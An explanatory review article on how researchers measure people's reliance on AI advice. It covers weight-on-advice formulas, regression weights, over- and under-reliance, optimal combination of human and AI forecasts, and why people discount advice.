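# Automation bias and anchoring when people consult AI after forming their own estimates

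## How experiments measure the influence of advice

People often ask an AI system about a question they have already answered for themselves. A manager who has forecast next month's orders might check the figure with a chatbot, or a doctor who has read a scan might look at what the software found. Two errors can then occur. Anchoring occurs when a starting value shifts a later estimate more than the information in that value warrants. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß note in *Assimilation to External Cues* that even random numbers can sway people's estimates of quantities. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. To study either error, researchers first need to measure how far the AI's answer changed the person's own.

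Suppose a woman estimates that two towns are 100 kilometres apart. She then sees an AI system's estimate of 140 kilometres and revises hers to 120.

Psychologists were studying how people use advice from other humans long before chatbots. Most of them use a procedure called the judge-advisor system, which goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The "judge" alone makes the decision, and the "advisor" is the person or system that supplies the advice. The judge records a first estimate (such as 100), sees the advice (such as 140), and then either keeps the first estimate or changes it (for example, to 120). Because the judge records the first estimate before seeing the advice, the experimenter can treat it as what the judge thought unaided.

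The questions usually have a known numerical answer. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* lists calories in food, dates of historical events and distances between cities as typical topics, and explains that numerical answers allow advice taking to be measured on a continuous scale. The AI's answers are often scripted. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI advice and found that seven had simulated the AI. Scripting lets the experimenter decide how accurate the advice is and how far it lies from the truth, but makes the experiment somewhat less realistic.

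### Weight on advice

The standard measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

For the two towns, the weight is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20/40 = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 100 and 1 if she had adopted 140. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, trace the formula to a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer. Because the units cancel, researchers can compare movement on estimates in kilometres with movement on estimates in calories. The weight measures how far she moved, but not how far she should have moved, which depends on how accurate she and the AI each are.

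The trouble is in the denominator. Here is the same first estimate of 100 with different advice and different final answers:

| Advice | Final estimate | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 120 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 105 | undefined |
| 102 | 105 | 2.5 |
| 102 | 99 | −0.5 |
| 140 | 150 | 1.25 |
| 140 | 95 | −0.125 |

When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, a small revision can produce a large positive or negative weight. Moving from 100 to 105 kilometres after advice of 102 gives a weight of 2.5, five times the weight for moving from 100 to 120 after advice of 140. Weights are above 1 when people overshoot the advice and below 0 when they move away from it. People may really do either, but such weights cannot be read as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice.

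Researchers correct for this by adjusting the data. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, for instance, dropped every round in which the advice was fewer than five units from the first forecast, then set any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Both adjustments lose information. Setting negative ratios to 0 makes people who moved away from the advice look the same as people who ignored it. Dropping rounds with close advice removes cases in which the advice can affect people's confidence. In six experiments with human advice, Schultze and colleagues found that people were much more likely to keep their first estimate when the advice was close to it, which scores as a weight of 0, but that close advice also raised their confidence in the answer they kept. If the AI had said 101, the woman with the two towns might well have stayed at 100 and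 felt surer of it, an effect that her weight of 0 would not show.

Average weights can also mislead, because individual weights typically cluster at 0, at 1, and somewhere in between (Himmelstein, 2022, drawing on Soll and Larrick, 2009). Some people choose between their own answer and the advisor's, while others blend the two. An average weight of 0.5 could therefore come from a group in which everyone went halfway, or from one in which half ignored the advice and half copied it. Himmelstein adds that weights of exactly 0 tend to influence the average heavily, so a low mean may reflect some people who did not move at all and others who moved a fair distance. He proposes a two-part model that estimates the chance that a person keeps their own answer, adopts the advice or blends the two, and then how much weight the blenders give the advice.

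### The regression alternative

A different repair avoids the division altogether. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, argue that ratio formulas cause several measurement problems and tie research to one kind of experiment. They propose to estimate the weight by regression. In the form that Rebholz (2023) gives for a single piece of advice, the model is

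$$\text{final} = w \times \text{advice} + (1 - w) \times \text{first} + \text{error}$$

Here *w* serves as the weight on advice, and the analyst finds the value that best fits many final estimates at once. "Mixed-effects" means that *w* can vary across people and questions around a common average.

Suppose the woman completes two rounds. In the first, she moves 20 units toward advice that is 40 away (a ratio of 0.5), and in the second she moves 5 units toward advice that is 2 away (a ratio of 2.5). The average of the two ratios is 1.5, which is close to neither. The simplest version of the regression picks the *w* that minimizes the squared errors, which is (20 × 40 + 5 × 2) / (40² + 2²) = 810/1604, or about 0.505. In general, least squares weights each round's ratio by the square of the gap between advice and first estimate, so a round with a relatively small gap has little effect and a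 round with no gap has none.

That property removes the instability, but it also changes what is measured. Liu and Sinchaisri report both measures for the same people, and the results differ sharply. Their 69 participants played city managers who forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme, then saw a recommendation and forecast again. The screen attributed the recommendation to an "enterprise AI" (a municipal decision-support system), a "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert, though the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance.

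| Source of advice | Weight by pooled regression | Weight by averaged ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI had the most influence of the three sources when measured by regression and the least when measured by averaged ratios. Neither ranking is reliable, because the uncertainty intervals around the regression weights overlap almost entirely, none of the differences between the averaged ratios is statistically reliable, and each source appeared with different tasks in a fixed order. The gap between the two measures for the enterprise AI is harder to dismiss. A reader who saw only the regression weight of 0.65 would conclude that people mostly deferred to the AI, while a reader who saw only the averaged ratio of 0.38 would conclude that they mostly kept to their own forecasts.

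Extreme ratios do not explain the discrepancy. Liu and Sinchaisri tried several rules for excluding small gaps and cutting off extreme values, and the average for the enterprise AI stayed at 0.38 or 0.39. The remaining explanation is that the regression weights each round by the squared gap between the advice and the person's own forecast, so people must have covered a larger share of the distance when the gap was large. The averaged ratio, which counts every round equally, is the better summary of a typical consultation. The regression is more useful for studying consultations that could change the answer a lot. If a study reports a single number without explaining how it was calculated, readers cannot tell which of these it describes.

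The regression can also measure the influence of several advisors at once. When the same participants saw both AI recommendations together, the fitted weights were 0.37 on the enterprise AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast.

Neither measure isolates the effect of the advice. In the first part of the game, participants' average error fell from 69.4 to 45.6 between the first and final forecasts, but no group had a chance to revise its forecasts without advice. Some participants might have improved just by thinking again. Liu and Sinchaisri describe the drop only as a change within the round.

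### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions that people make with an AI's help are choices between two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, so experiments can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the three-step procedure with such choices. The 348 participants predicted, for example, whether a person with a given age, education and job earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They gave a first prediction, saw what one or more AI models predicted and why, and then gave a final prediction. Each model was right 70% of the time.

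When a question has only two possible answers, the advice is either right or wrong and the person either follows or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | correct reliance | under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | over-reliance | correct rejection |

Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Experiments need to measure both, because anything that makes people more willing to accept advice in general will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Imagine two people, Ana and Ben, who each take 100 pieces of advice from an AI that is right 70 times. Ana follows 56 of the 70 right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Both rates are 80%, so she shows no discrimination, which is the ability to tell right advice from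 wrong. She makes 62 correct decisions, fewer than the 70 she would have made by always following the AI. Ben does show discrimination, following 63 of the right answers and only 6 of the wrong ones, and he makes 87 correct decisions.

These definitions can mislead because they ignore the person's first answer. Say Ana's first answer was wrong, the AI then gave the same wrong answer, and she kept it. The table counts this as over-reliance, although she would have made the mistake without any AI. Raees and Papangelis describe a stricter approach, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that includes only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. It measures how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies in the review used this approach and ten used the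 older one.

Studies can use "over-reliance" for quite different measures, and the choice of measure can change the figure a great deal. Suppose the AI gave Ana 30 wrong answers. She followed 24 of them, of which 18 matched her initial answer and 6 changed her mind. She disagreed with the other 6 and kept her own answer. Her over-reliance is 80% (24 of 30) if one counts every wrong answer she followed, but 50% (6 of 12) if one counts only the wrong answers she initially disagreed with. A formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. If Ana had 40 disagreements in total, this formula gives a rate of 15% (6 of 40).

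### When the AI answers first

Everything so far assumes the estimate-first order, in which the person records an answer, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. In the AI-first order, the person sees the AI's answer before or while forming a judgment, as when software marks a suspicious spot on a scan before the radiologist has looked at it. Sniezek and Buckley compared different orders in 1995. Rader, Soll and Larrick did so in five studies in *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015), calling the orders "independent-then-revise" and "dependent".

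When people see the AI's answer before making their own estimate, there is no first estimate to put into the formula. If a man sees 140 and then answers 120, the AI may have raised his answer from 100, or he may have been going to say 120 anyway. He may also have been going to say 130 and lowered his answer because 140 seemed too high. Asking him afterwards what he would have said does not help much, since he has already seen the AI's number.

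Experiments can measure the influence of advice without collecting first estimates, by randomly assigning people to answer with or without seeing the AI's number. If those who don't see it average 100 and those who see 140 average 118, the advice shifted the group by 18 of a possible 40 units, a weight of 0.45. This weight describes the group and doesn't show how much the advice influenced any one person. The average would be 118 if everyone moved 45% of the way toward the AI's number, or if 45% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. Group comparisons also need more participants, because people's unaided guesses differ widely and, without a first estimate from each person, those differences can't be subtracted out.

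The full distribution of answers shows some of the information that an average hides. Rader and colleagues found that people who saw the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it than people who made their own estimates before seeing it. They concluded from this difference, which no single participant's answer could have revealed, that the advice-first group had adjusted away from the advice.

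For yes-or-no decisions, too, researchers need a first answer to count how often people switched. This is probably one reason why most experiments on AI advice ask for an estimate first. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order and four showed the AI's advice alongside the question (some did both). Most published figures on how much people rely on AI therefore come from people who had already committed to an answer.

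## How far a person should move toward an AI's answer

The best weight on advice depends on how accurate the person and the AI are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes, so a weight of 0.5 is not too high or too low in itself. Statisticians worked out how to calculate the best weights for a very similar problem, combining two forecasts of the same quantity. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, credits the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

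### Two estimates with independent errors

Suppose a sales manager forecasts next month's orders and then sees an AI's forecast. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many months. The manager's typical error, measured as a standard deviation (the square root of the average squared error), is 10 orders, and the AI's is 5. The variances are the squares of these errors, $\sigma_H^2 = 100$ for the manager and $\sigma_A^2 = 25$ for the AI.

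If the manager gives the AI's forecast a weight of *w*, her final error is *w* times the AI's error plus (1 − *w*) times her own. When the two errors are independent, so that the size and direction of one give no clue to the other, her expected squared error is

$$w^2\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_H^2$$

A larger *w* lets in more of the AI's error and less of hers. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

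$$2w\sigma_A^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_H^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

The best weight on the AI is therefore the human variance divided by the sum of the two variances, or 100/125 = 0.8. Liu and Sinchaisri reach the same rule from Bayes' theorem, by treating the person's own view as a prior belief and the advice as a noisy observation. Other weights give the manager these typical errors:

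| Weight on the AI | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 5 |

At the best weight her error is about 4.5, lower than the AI's 5, even though her own forecast is only half as accurate as the AI's. She doesn't need to find that weight exactly, since 0.7 and 0.9 are nearly as good and any weight between 0.6 and 1 beats the AI alone. But going halfway gives her a larger error than copying the AI would.

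The formula gives a weight of 0.5 only when the two variances are equal. An experimenter who treats 0.5 as ideal and any lower weight as stubbornness is assuming that the person and the advisor are equally accurate.

It also assumes that both sources are unbiased and that the cost of an error grows with the square of its size. If the AI's forecasts run 8 orders too high on average, the manager should subtract 8 from each before combining it with hers. If running out of stock costs her more than overstocking, the best weights can change. *Forecast combinations* notes that they depend on how lopsided the costs are.

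### When the errors are correlated

The AI's errors and the manager's may well be related. Both might have relied on the same market report, for example, and both will then be wrong if the report is. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the expected squared error gains a third term, $2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_H\sigma_A$, and the best weight on the AI becomes

$$w = \frac{\sigma_H^2 - \rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_A^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}$$

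With the same typical errors of 10 and 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 25 = 75 and the denominator is 125 − 50 = 75. The best weight on the AI's forecast is 1, so the manager should drop her own forecast and adopt the AI's.

It may seem odd that her forecast becomes worthless when it is no less accurate than before. A model by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, helps to explain it. In the model, the person and the AI each average some pieces of evidence from a common pool. Suppose that each piece is a report from a sales representative, and that a forecast from one report alone has a typical error of 20. The manager has 4 reports, which gives her an error of 20/√4 = 10. The AI has 16, which gives it an error of 20/√16 = 5. What she can add depends on how many of her reports the AI already has:

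| Her reports that the AI also has | Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Typical error after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 4.8 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |

In the first row, a weight of 0.8 counts all 20 reports equally. In the last row, the AI's average already includes everything she knows, so any weight on her own forecast would count her four reports twice. Her forecast is then the AI's with extra noise, and *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) points out that such a forecast should get no weight.

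Private information has the opposite effect. If the manager knows that a large customer cancelled this morning and the AI does not, her usual record understates how much she should rely on herself this month. If the AI's typical error in months with a late cancellation is 20 while hers stays at 10, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI falls from 0.8 to 100/500 = 0.2. A person who can recognise these exceptional months can do better than someone who uses the average weight every time. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some experimental support, as people's decisions improved more when the AI model had more information that they lacked.

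When the correlation is above 0.5, the formula gives a weight above 1. At 0.8 the weight is 1.33, so a manager who forecast 100 and saw 130 from the AI should answer 140. This is because both forecasts are probably too low, hers by more, which would put the truth above 130. In general, the weight is above 1 when the correlation exceeds the AI's typical error divided by the person's.

Few people should try to calculate the best weights for their own estimate and the AI's, because those weights become very unstable when the two forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, as Radchenko and colleagues show. With a correlation of 0.9 and typical errors of 5.5 for the person and 5 for the AI, the best weight on the AI is 0.96. If the errors are swapped, it is 0.04. Nobody knows their own accuracy precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. Even professional forecasters with long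 records struggle to estimate the weights, and Elliott calls it a long-standing puzzle that simple averages perform so well against combinations that should be better in theory.

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, points out that two equally accurate judges should each get half the weight, however correlated their errors are. Correlation only reduces how much they gain by averaging. If each judge's typical error is 10, averaging reduces it to 7.1 when their errors are independent, but only to 9.5 when the correlation is 0.8. So when errors are highly correlated, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 is only slightly better than ignoring it, and a small mistake about who is more accurate can mean that 0.5 is far from the best weight.

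The same arithmetic limits the value of asking several chatbots. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If three AIs each had a typical error of 5, the average of their answers would have a typical error of 2.9 with independent errors and 4.7 with errors correlated at 0.8.

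### Combining probabilities

Averaging can fail when the estimates are probabilities. Suppose a supplier is late half the time. A manager puts the chance of a late delivery at 70% based on what she has heard, and an AI working from entirely different evidence puts it at 80%. Any average lies between 70% and 80%, but their separate reasons to expect a delay together justify an estimate above 80%.

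The right method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Her odds are 70/30, or 2.33, and the AI's are 80/20, or 4. Each figure shows how far one body of evidence has shifted the odds from the starting point of 1. Independent evidence multiplies, so the combined odds are 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, which is a probability of 90%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. When the starting probability is not 50%, its log odds have to come off once, because both judgments already include them:

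$$\text{log odds}_{\text{final}} = \text{log odds}_{\text{person}} + \text{log odds}_{\text{AI}} - \text{log odds}_{\text{start}}$$

If a person moves from 70% to 90% after advice of 80%, their score on the ordinary weight-on-advice measure is 2. A researcher who reduced that score to 1 would be treating correct reasoning as an error. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call moving past the advice in this way synergy and argue that a rule for learning from other people's opinions should allow it.

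Amin and colleagues give a medical example in which synergy makes a large difference. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag multiplies the odds of disease by 70, which raises the probability from 0.1% to 6.5%. If the flags are independent, two of them multiply the odds by 4,900 and raise the probability to 83.1%. Averaging the doctor's and the AI's estimates would leave it at 6.5%, and the patient would probably go untreated.

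Now suppose the doctor and the AI both flagged the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, and the AI noticed nothing else. The second flag adds no evidence, so the right answer is still 6.5%. A doctor who multiplies the odds again counts the shadow twice and arrives at 83.1%. The two opinions look identical in both cases, so the doctor has to know where the AI's opinion came from to tell which answer is right.

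Most real cases lie between these extremes. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the weights for a person and an AI who start from even odds and have equally informative evidence. If the person already has a share λ of the AI's evidence, they should multiply each estimate's log-odds by 1/(1 + λ) and add the results. Suppose both say 70%. With no overlap, both weights are 1 and the answer is 84%. With half the evidence shared, the weights are 2/3 and the answer is 76%. With all of it shared, the weights are 1/2, so the answer is the average of the two log-odds and stays at 70%.

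People who ignore the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own can do worse with the AI than without it. In Kong and colleagues' model, when a person already has 90% of the AI's evidence and gives the AI the full weight it would deserve as an independent source, she does worse if its evidence is less than 80% as informative as hers. If she gives it half that weight, the threshold drops to 60%. Some distrust of an AI can therefore protect a person from double counting, even if she has never thought about overlap. How serious the problem is in practice depends on the task. In data on people answering exam questions with an AI's help, Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

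### Choosing between two answers

The usual measures of over-reliance and under-reliance, including those in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. They are easy to calculate but a poor test of whether a person chose sensibly, because people don't know whether the advice is right when they decide whether to follow it.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a man is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in six cases out of seven. If he has no other information, he should follow it whenever they disagree, although one time in seven he will give up a correct answer for a wrong one. A single such case is not evidence that he reasoned badly. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) call reliance "outcome-graded" when it is judged by its results. They contrast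 this with "strategy-graded" reliance, which is judged by comparing how well the person and the AI could be expected to do.

The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. Ana, from the earlier example, followed the AI's wrong answers as often as its right ones. She relied on the AI far too much if judged by outcomes. But since she could not tell right answers from wrong ones, she would have done better to follow the AI every time, so she relied on it too little given what she was able to notice.

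Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this idea into a measurement. They look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's score with three others:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person's own answer.
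- The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score that the ideal decision-maker could get if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

Suppose a loan officer disagrees with an AI about 100 applicants. Sixty are salaried, and the AI is right about 90% of them. Forty run small local businesses that she knows well, and the AI is right about only 25% of them. The baseline policy of always following the AI gives 54 + 10 = 64 correct decisions. The ideal policy is to follow it for the salaried applicants and overrule it for the business owners, which gives 54 + 30 = 84.

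The loan officer follows the AI for 50 of the salaried applicants and 20 of the business owners, and can expect 66 correct decisions. This is more than she or the AI would get alone, so she has achieved complementary performance, but it is 18 short of the benchmark of 84. Her reliance level is 70%, when the ideal is 60%. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI 70 times would get 79 correct. The 5 decisions between 84 and 79 are her reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often. The 13 between 79 and 66 are her discrimination loss, which comes from following it for the wrong applicants. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 20, which gives 25% and 65%.) Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the reliance loss, the smaller of the two.

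Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the loss came from people failing to distinguish the questions on which they should follow the AI from those on which they shouldn't. The size of that loss is uncertain because the main analysis calculates the ideal decision-maker's score from the experiment's own results, which gives the ideal some benefit of hindsight, although a coarser calculation led to the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so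 it can't be used to assess a manager who settles on a number in between.

Any such benchmark also depends on what people know about the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) points out that when people have no information about how an AI's recommendations relate to the truth, there is no unique correct way to update on them. Two people with different assumptions about the AI's accuracy can reasonably move by different amounts. If participants were never told that the AI is right 90% of the time, an experimenter can't fault them for not using that figure.

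### When the AI is much more accurate

As the AI improves relative to the person, the best weight on its answer approaches 1 and the person's own estimate adds less. If the manager's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 1, the best weight with independent errors is 0.99, and combining the forecasts lowers the error only from 1 to 0.995. A correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the best weight to 1 and removes even that gain. She can still contribute if she knows something the AI doesn't, such as the cancelled order, but a second opinion based on the same facts adds almost nothing.

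The same logic applies when a person chooses between two answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general readiness to accept it, and finds that greater readiness improves results when the AI is the more accurate of the two. Suppose a woman is right 60% of the time and an AI 80%, with independent errors. When they disagree, she accepts half of the AI's right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones, which makes her right 73.6% of the time overall. In the standard model of such judgments, if she were readier to accept advice but no better at judging it, she could accept 94% of the right answers and 77% of the wrong ones, and be right 80.9% of the time. Her best policy therefore includes accepting most of the AI's wrong answers when they disagree, which would look like severe over-reliance if each decision were judged by its outcome.

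A very accurate AI also makes complementary performance a poor test of how well people use advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker barely beat a policy of always following it, so participants had little room to outperform the AI.

Kong and colleagues' exam-question data show that how far a person should move toward an AI's answer can depend on the AI. Participants recorded an answer, saw a response from one of two models released in 2024, and answered again. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, they were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When they and the model disagreed, they followed it 70% of the time. A statistical rule based only on their stated confidence and the model's record on each question would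 have followed it 92% of the time and raised their accuracy to 87.7%. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the participants' having read the model's answer and being able to judge its reasoning, which the rule did not take into account.

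## Why people hold on to their own first estimate

People who get advice from other people usually move toward it less than they should. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting: giving one's own estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants. Harvey and Fischer had already reported the pattern in 1997, in the paper that introduced the weight-on-advice formula. *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding about how people use advice. Lee, Woo and colleagues, in *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022), put the typical movement at 30–35% of the way to the other person's estimate. At that rate, the woman who guessed 100 kilometres and then saw 140 would settle on 112 to 114.

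When the advisor is another participant picked at random, the advisor and the person receiving the advice are equally accurate on average, so people should give advice an average weight of about 0.5, and an average of 0.3 is too low.

Giving too little weight to a single, equally accurate advisor adds only a little error. Suppose everyone's typical error is 10 and their errors are independent. Giving one other person's estimate a weight of 0.5 cuts the error to 7.1, and a weight of 0.3 cuts it to 7.6. Discounting adds much more error when several opinions are available, because people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them (Yaniv, 2012). Someone who averages their own estimate equally with eight others has an error of 3.3, while someone who gives all eight a combined weight of 0.3 has an error of 7.1. Discounting also adds a lot of error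 when the advisor is much more accurate than the person being advised. If the advisor's typical error is 5, a weight of 0.3 leaves an error of 7.2, while the best weight would reduce it to 4.5.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

These findings come from studies of advice from humans, and people might treat advice from a machine differently. Two well-known papers from the 2010s seemed to show that they do, but in opposite directions.

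Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business-school students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. In the first study, about two-thirds of those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the humans, but people avoided it even after seeing it do better. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

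Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice and guessed again. Everyone saw the same number, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

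The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants had to rely entirely on one source, often after seeing the model's errors. Logg's participants saw no errors and could combine the advice with their own estimate. When Logg and her co-authors made people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm shrank. Professional forecasters also relied on it less than lay people did. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People therefore seem to resist giving up their own judgment more than they resist using algorithms. Even in Logg's study, people gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of only 0.45, less than they gave their own estimates.

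Later comparisons suggest that the label matters little. In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and others, lay people did four tasks with identical advice labelled as human or AI. Kovach and colleagues re-plotted the data and found that people updated their estimates similarly under both labels. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, the average weights people gave to AI and human advice also did not differ reliably.

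### Three explanations

Yaniv argues that egocentric discounting happens because people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. The woman in the two-towns example may remember driving between them, but she sees only the AI's answer of 140, not the reasons for it. If her own reasons are good, it is understandable that she leans toward her own answer, though doing so still makes her less accurate.

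She may instead be overconfident in her ability to estimate distances. She would then be weighting the two answers sensibly, given a wrong belief about their accuracy.

Anchoring could also produce the pattern without any such belief. She starts from 100, adjusts toward 140 and stops at the first answer that seems plausible. On this account, her final answer stays close to 100 because she started there, and starting from another source's number might have had the same effect.

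One simple alternative can be set aside, which is that people are bad at combining numbers. *Context of advice* cites experiments in which people combined estimates accurately when their own was not among them, and even allowed for differences in the advisors' ability. The trouble starts when one of the estimates is theirs. That is equally true on all three accounts, so separating them takes experiments that change one ingredient at a time:

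| Change to the experiment | Lack of access to the advisor's reasons | Overconfidence | Anchoring on one's own number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the advisor's reasons | Weight on advice rises | Little change | Little change |
| Correct people's beliefs about who is more accurate | Little change | Weight on advice rises | Little change |
| Remove the recorded first estimate | Little change | Little change | Weight on advice rises |

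Real experiments are harder to interpret, because a good explanation from the advisor may also lower a person's confidence. Lee and colleagues' experiments show this difficulty. Participants in South Korea rated companies' credit, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their ratings. Their first ratings remained strong anchors even when the AI's ratings were far from their own. When participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year, they depended less on their first ratings. Anchoring would explain this, because a second starting value competes with the first. But last year's rating is also real evidence about this year's, so a person with no anchoring bias would use it too.

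### Reasons and overconfidence in a pension experiment

An experiment on pension portfolios is relevant to the first two explanations. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. All had workplace pensions in which the employee bears the investment risk. They made a first allocation, saw one recommended by an AI, and could then revise their own. A bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

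The researchers used two preset recommendations, a risky one from GPT-4 Turbo and a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both were leading models when the experiment ran in spring 2024. Each participant saw one of the two, chosen at random, and knew only that it came from an AI.

A portfolio is a list of numbers, so the weight on advice needs a small extension. Write the person's change to each product as one list and the change that the AI recommended as another. The weight is then

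$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{sum of (actual change} \times \text{recommended change)}}{\text{sum of (recommended change)}^2}$$

Suppose a man has all his money in deposits and the AI recommends moving 40 percentage points into shares. He moves 20 points instead, 10 into shares and 10 into property. The numerator is (−20 × −40) + (10 × 40) + (10 × 0) = 1,200 and the denominator is 40² + 40² = 3,200, so the weight he gives the advice is 0.375. If he had put all 20 points into shares, it would have been 0.5.

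Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation. The mean weight on advice among the 323 was 0.51. Counting the 77 who changed nothing as zeros lowers it to 0.41, which is the better figure to compare with most other studies because they include people who don't move.

The random assignment gives a separate check that the advice caused the movement. Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line from the cautious recommendation (0) to the risky one (1). People who saw the risky recommendation ended 0.37 further along the line than those who saw the cautious one (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). If people had only been reconsidering their first allocation, the two groups would have ended in the same place.

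To see whether reasons mattered, the researchers gave half of the participants a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Final portfolios reflected 41% of the difference between the two recommendations with the paragraph and 32% without it. Yaniv's explanation predicts a gap in this direction, but chance could easily produce one this large (p = 0.18). The paragraph was also generic and gave much less detail than people have about their own reasons.

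The evidence on overconfidence is stronger. After deciding, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% had such a portfolio. People who wrongly believed this closed about 14% of the distance between their portfolio and the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as others did, but more of the change was in directions the AI had not suggested. Since Choi and colleagues asked the question after the decision, some participants may have ignored the advice first and later justified this by overrating their own portfolio.

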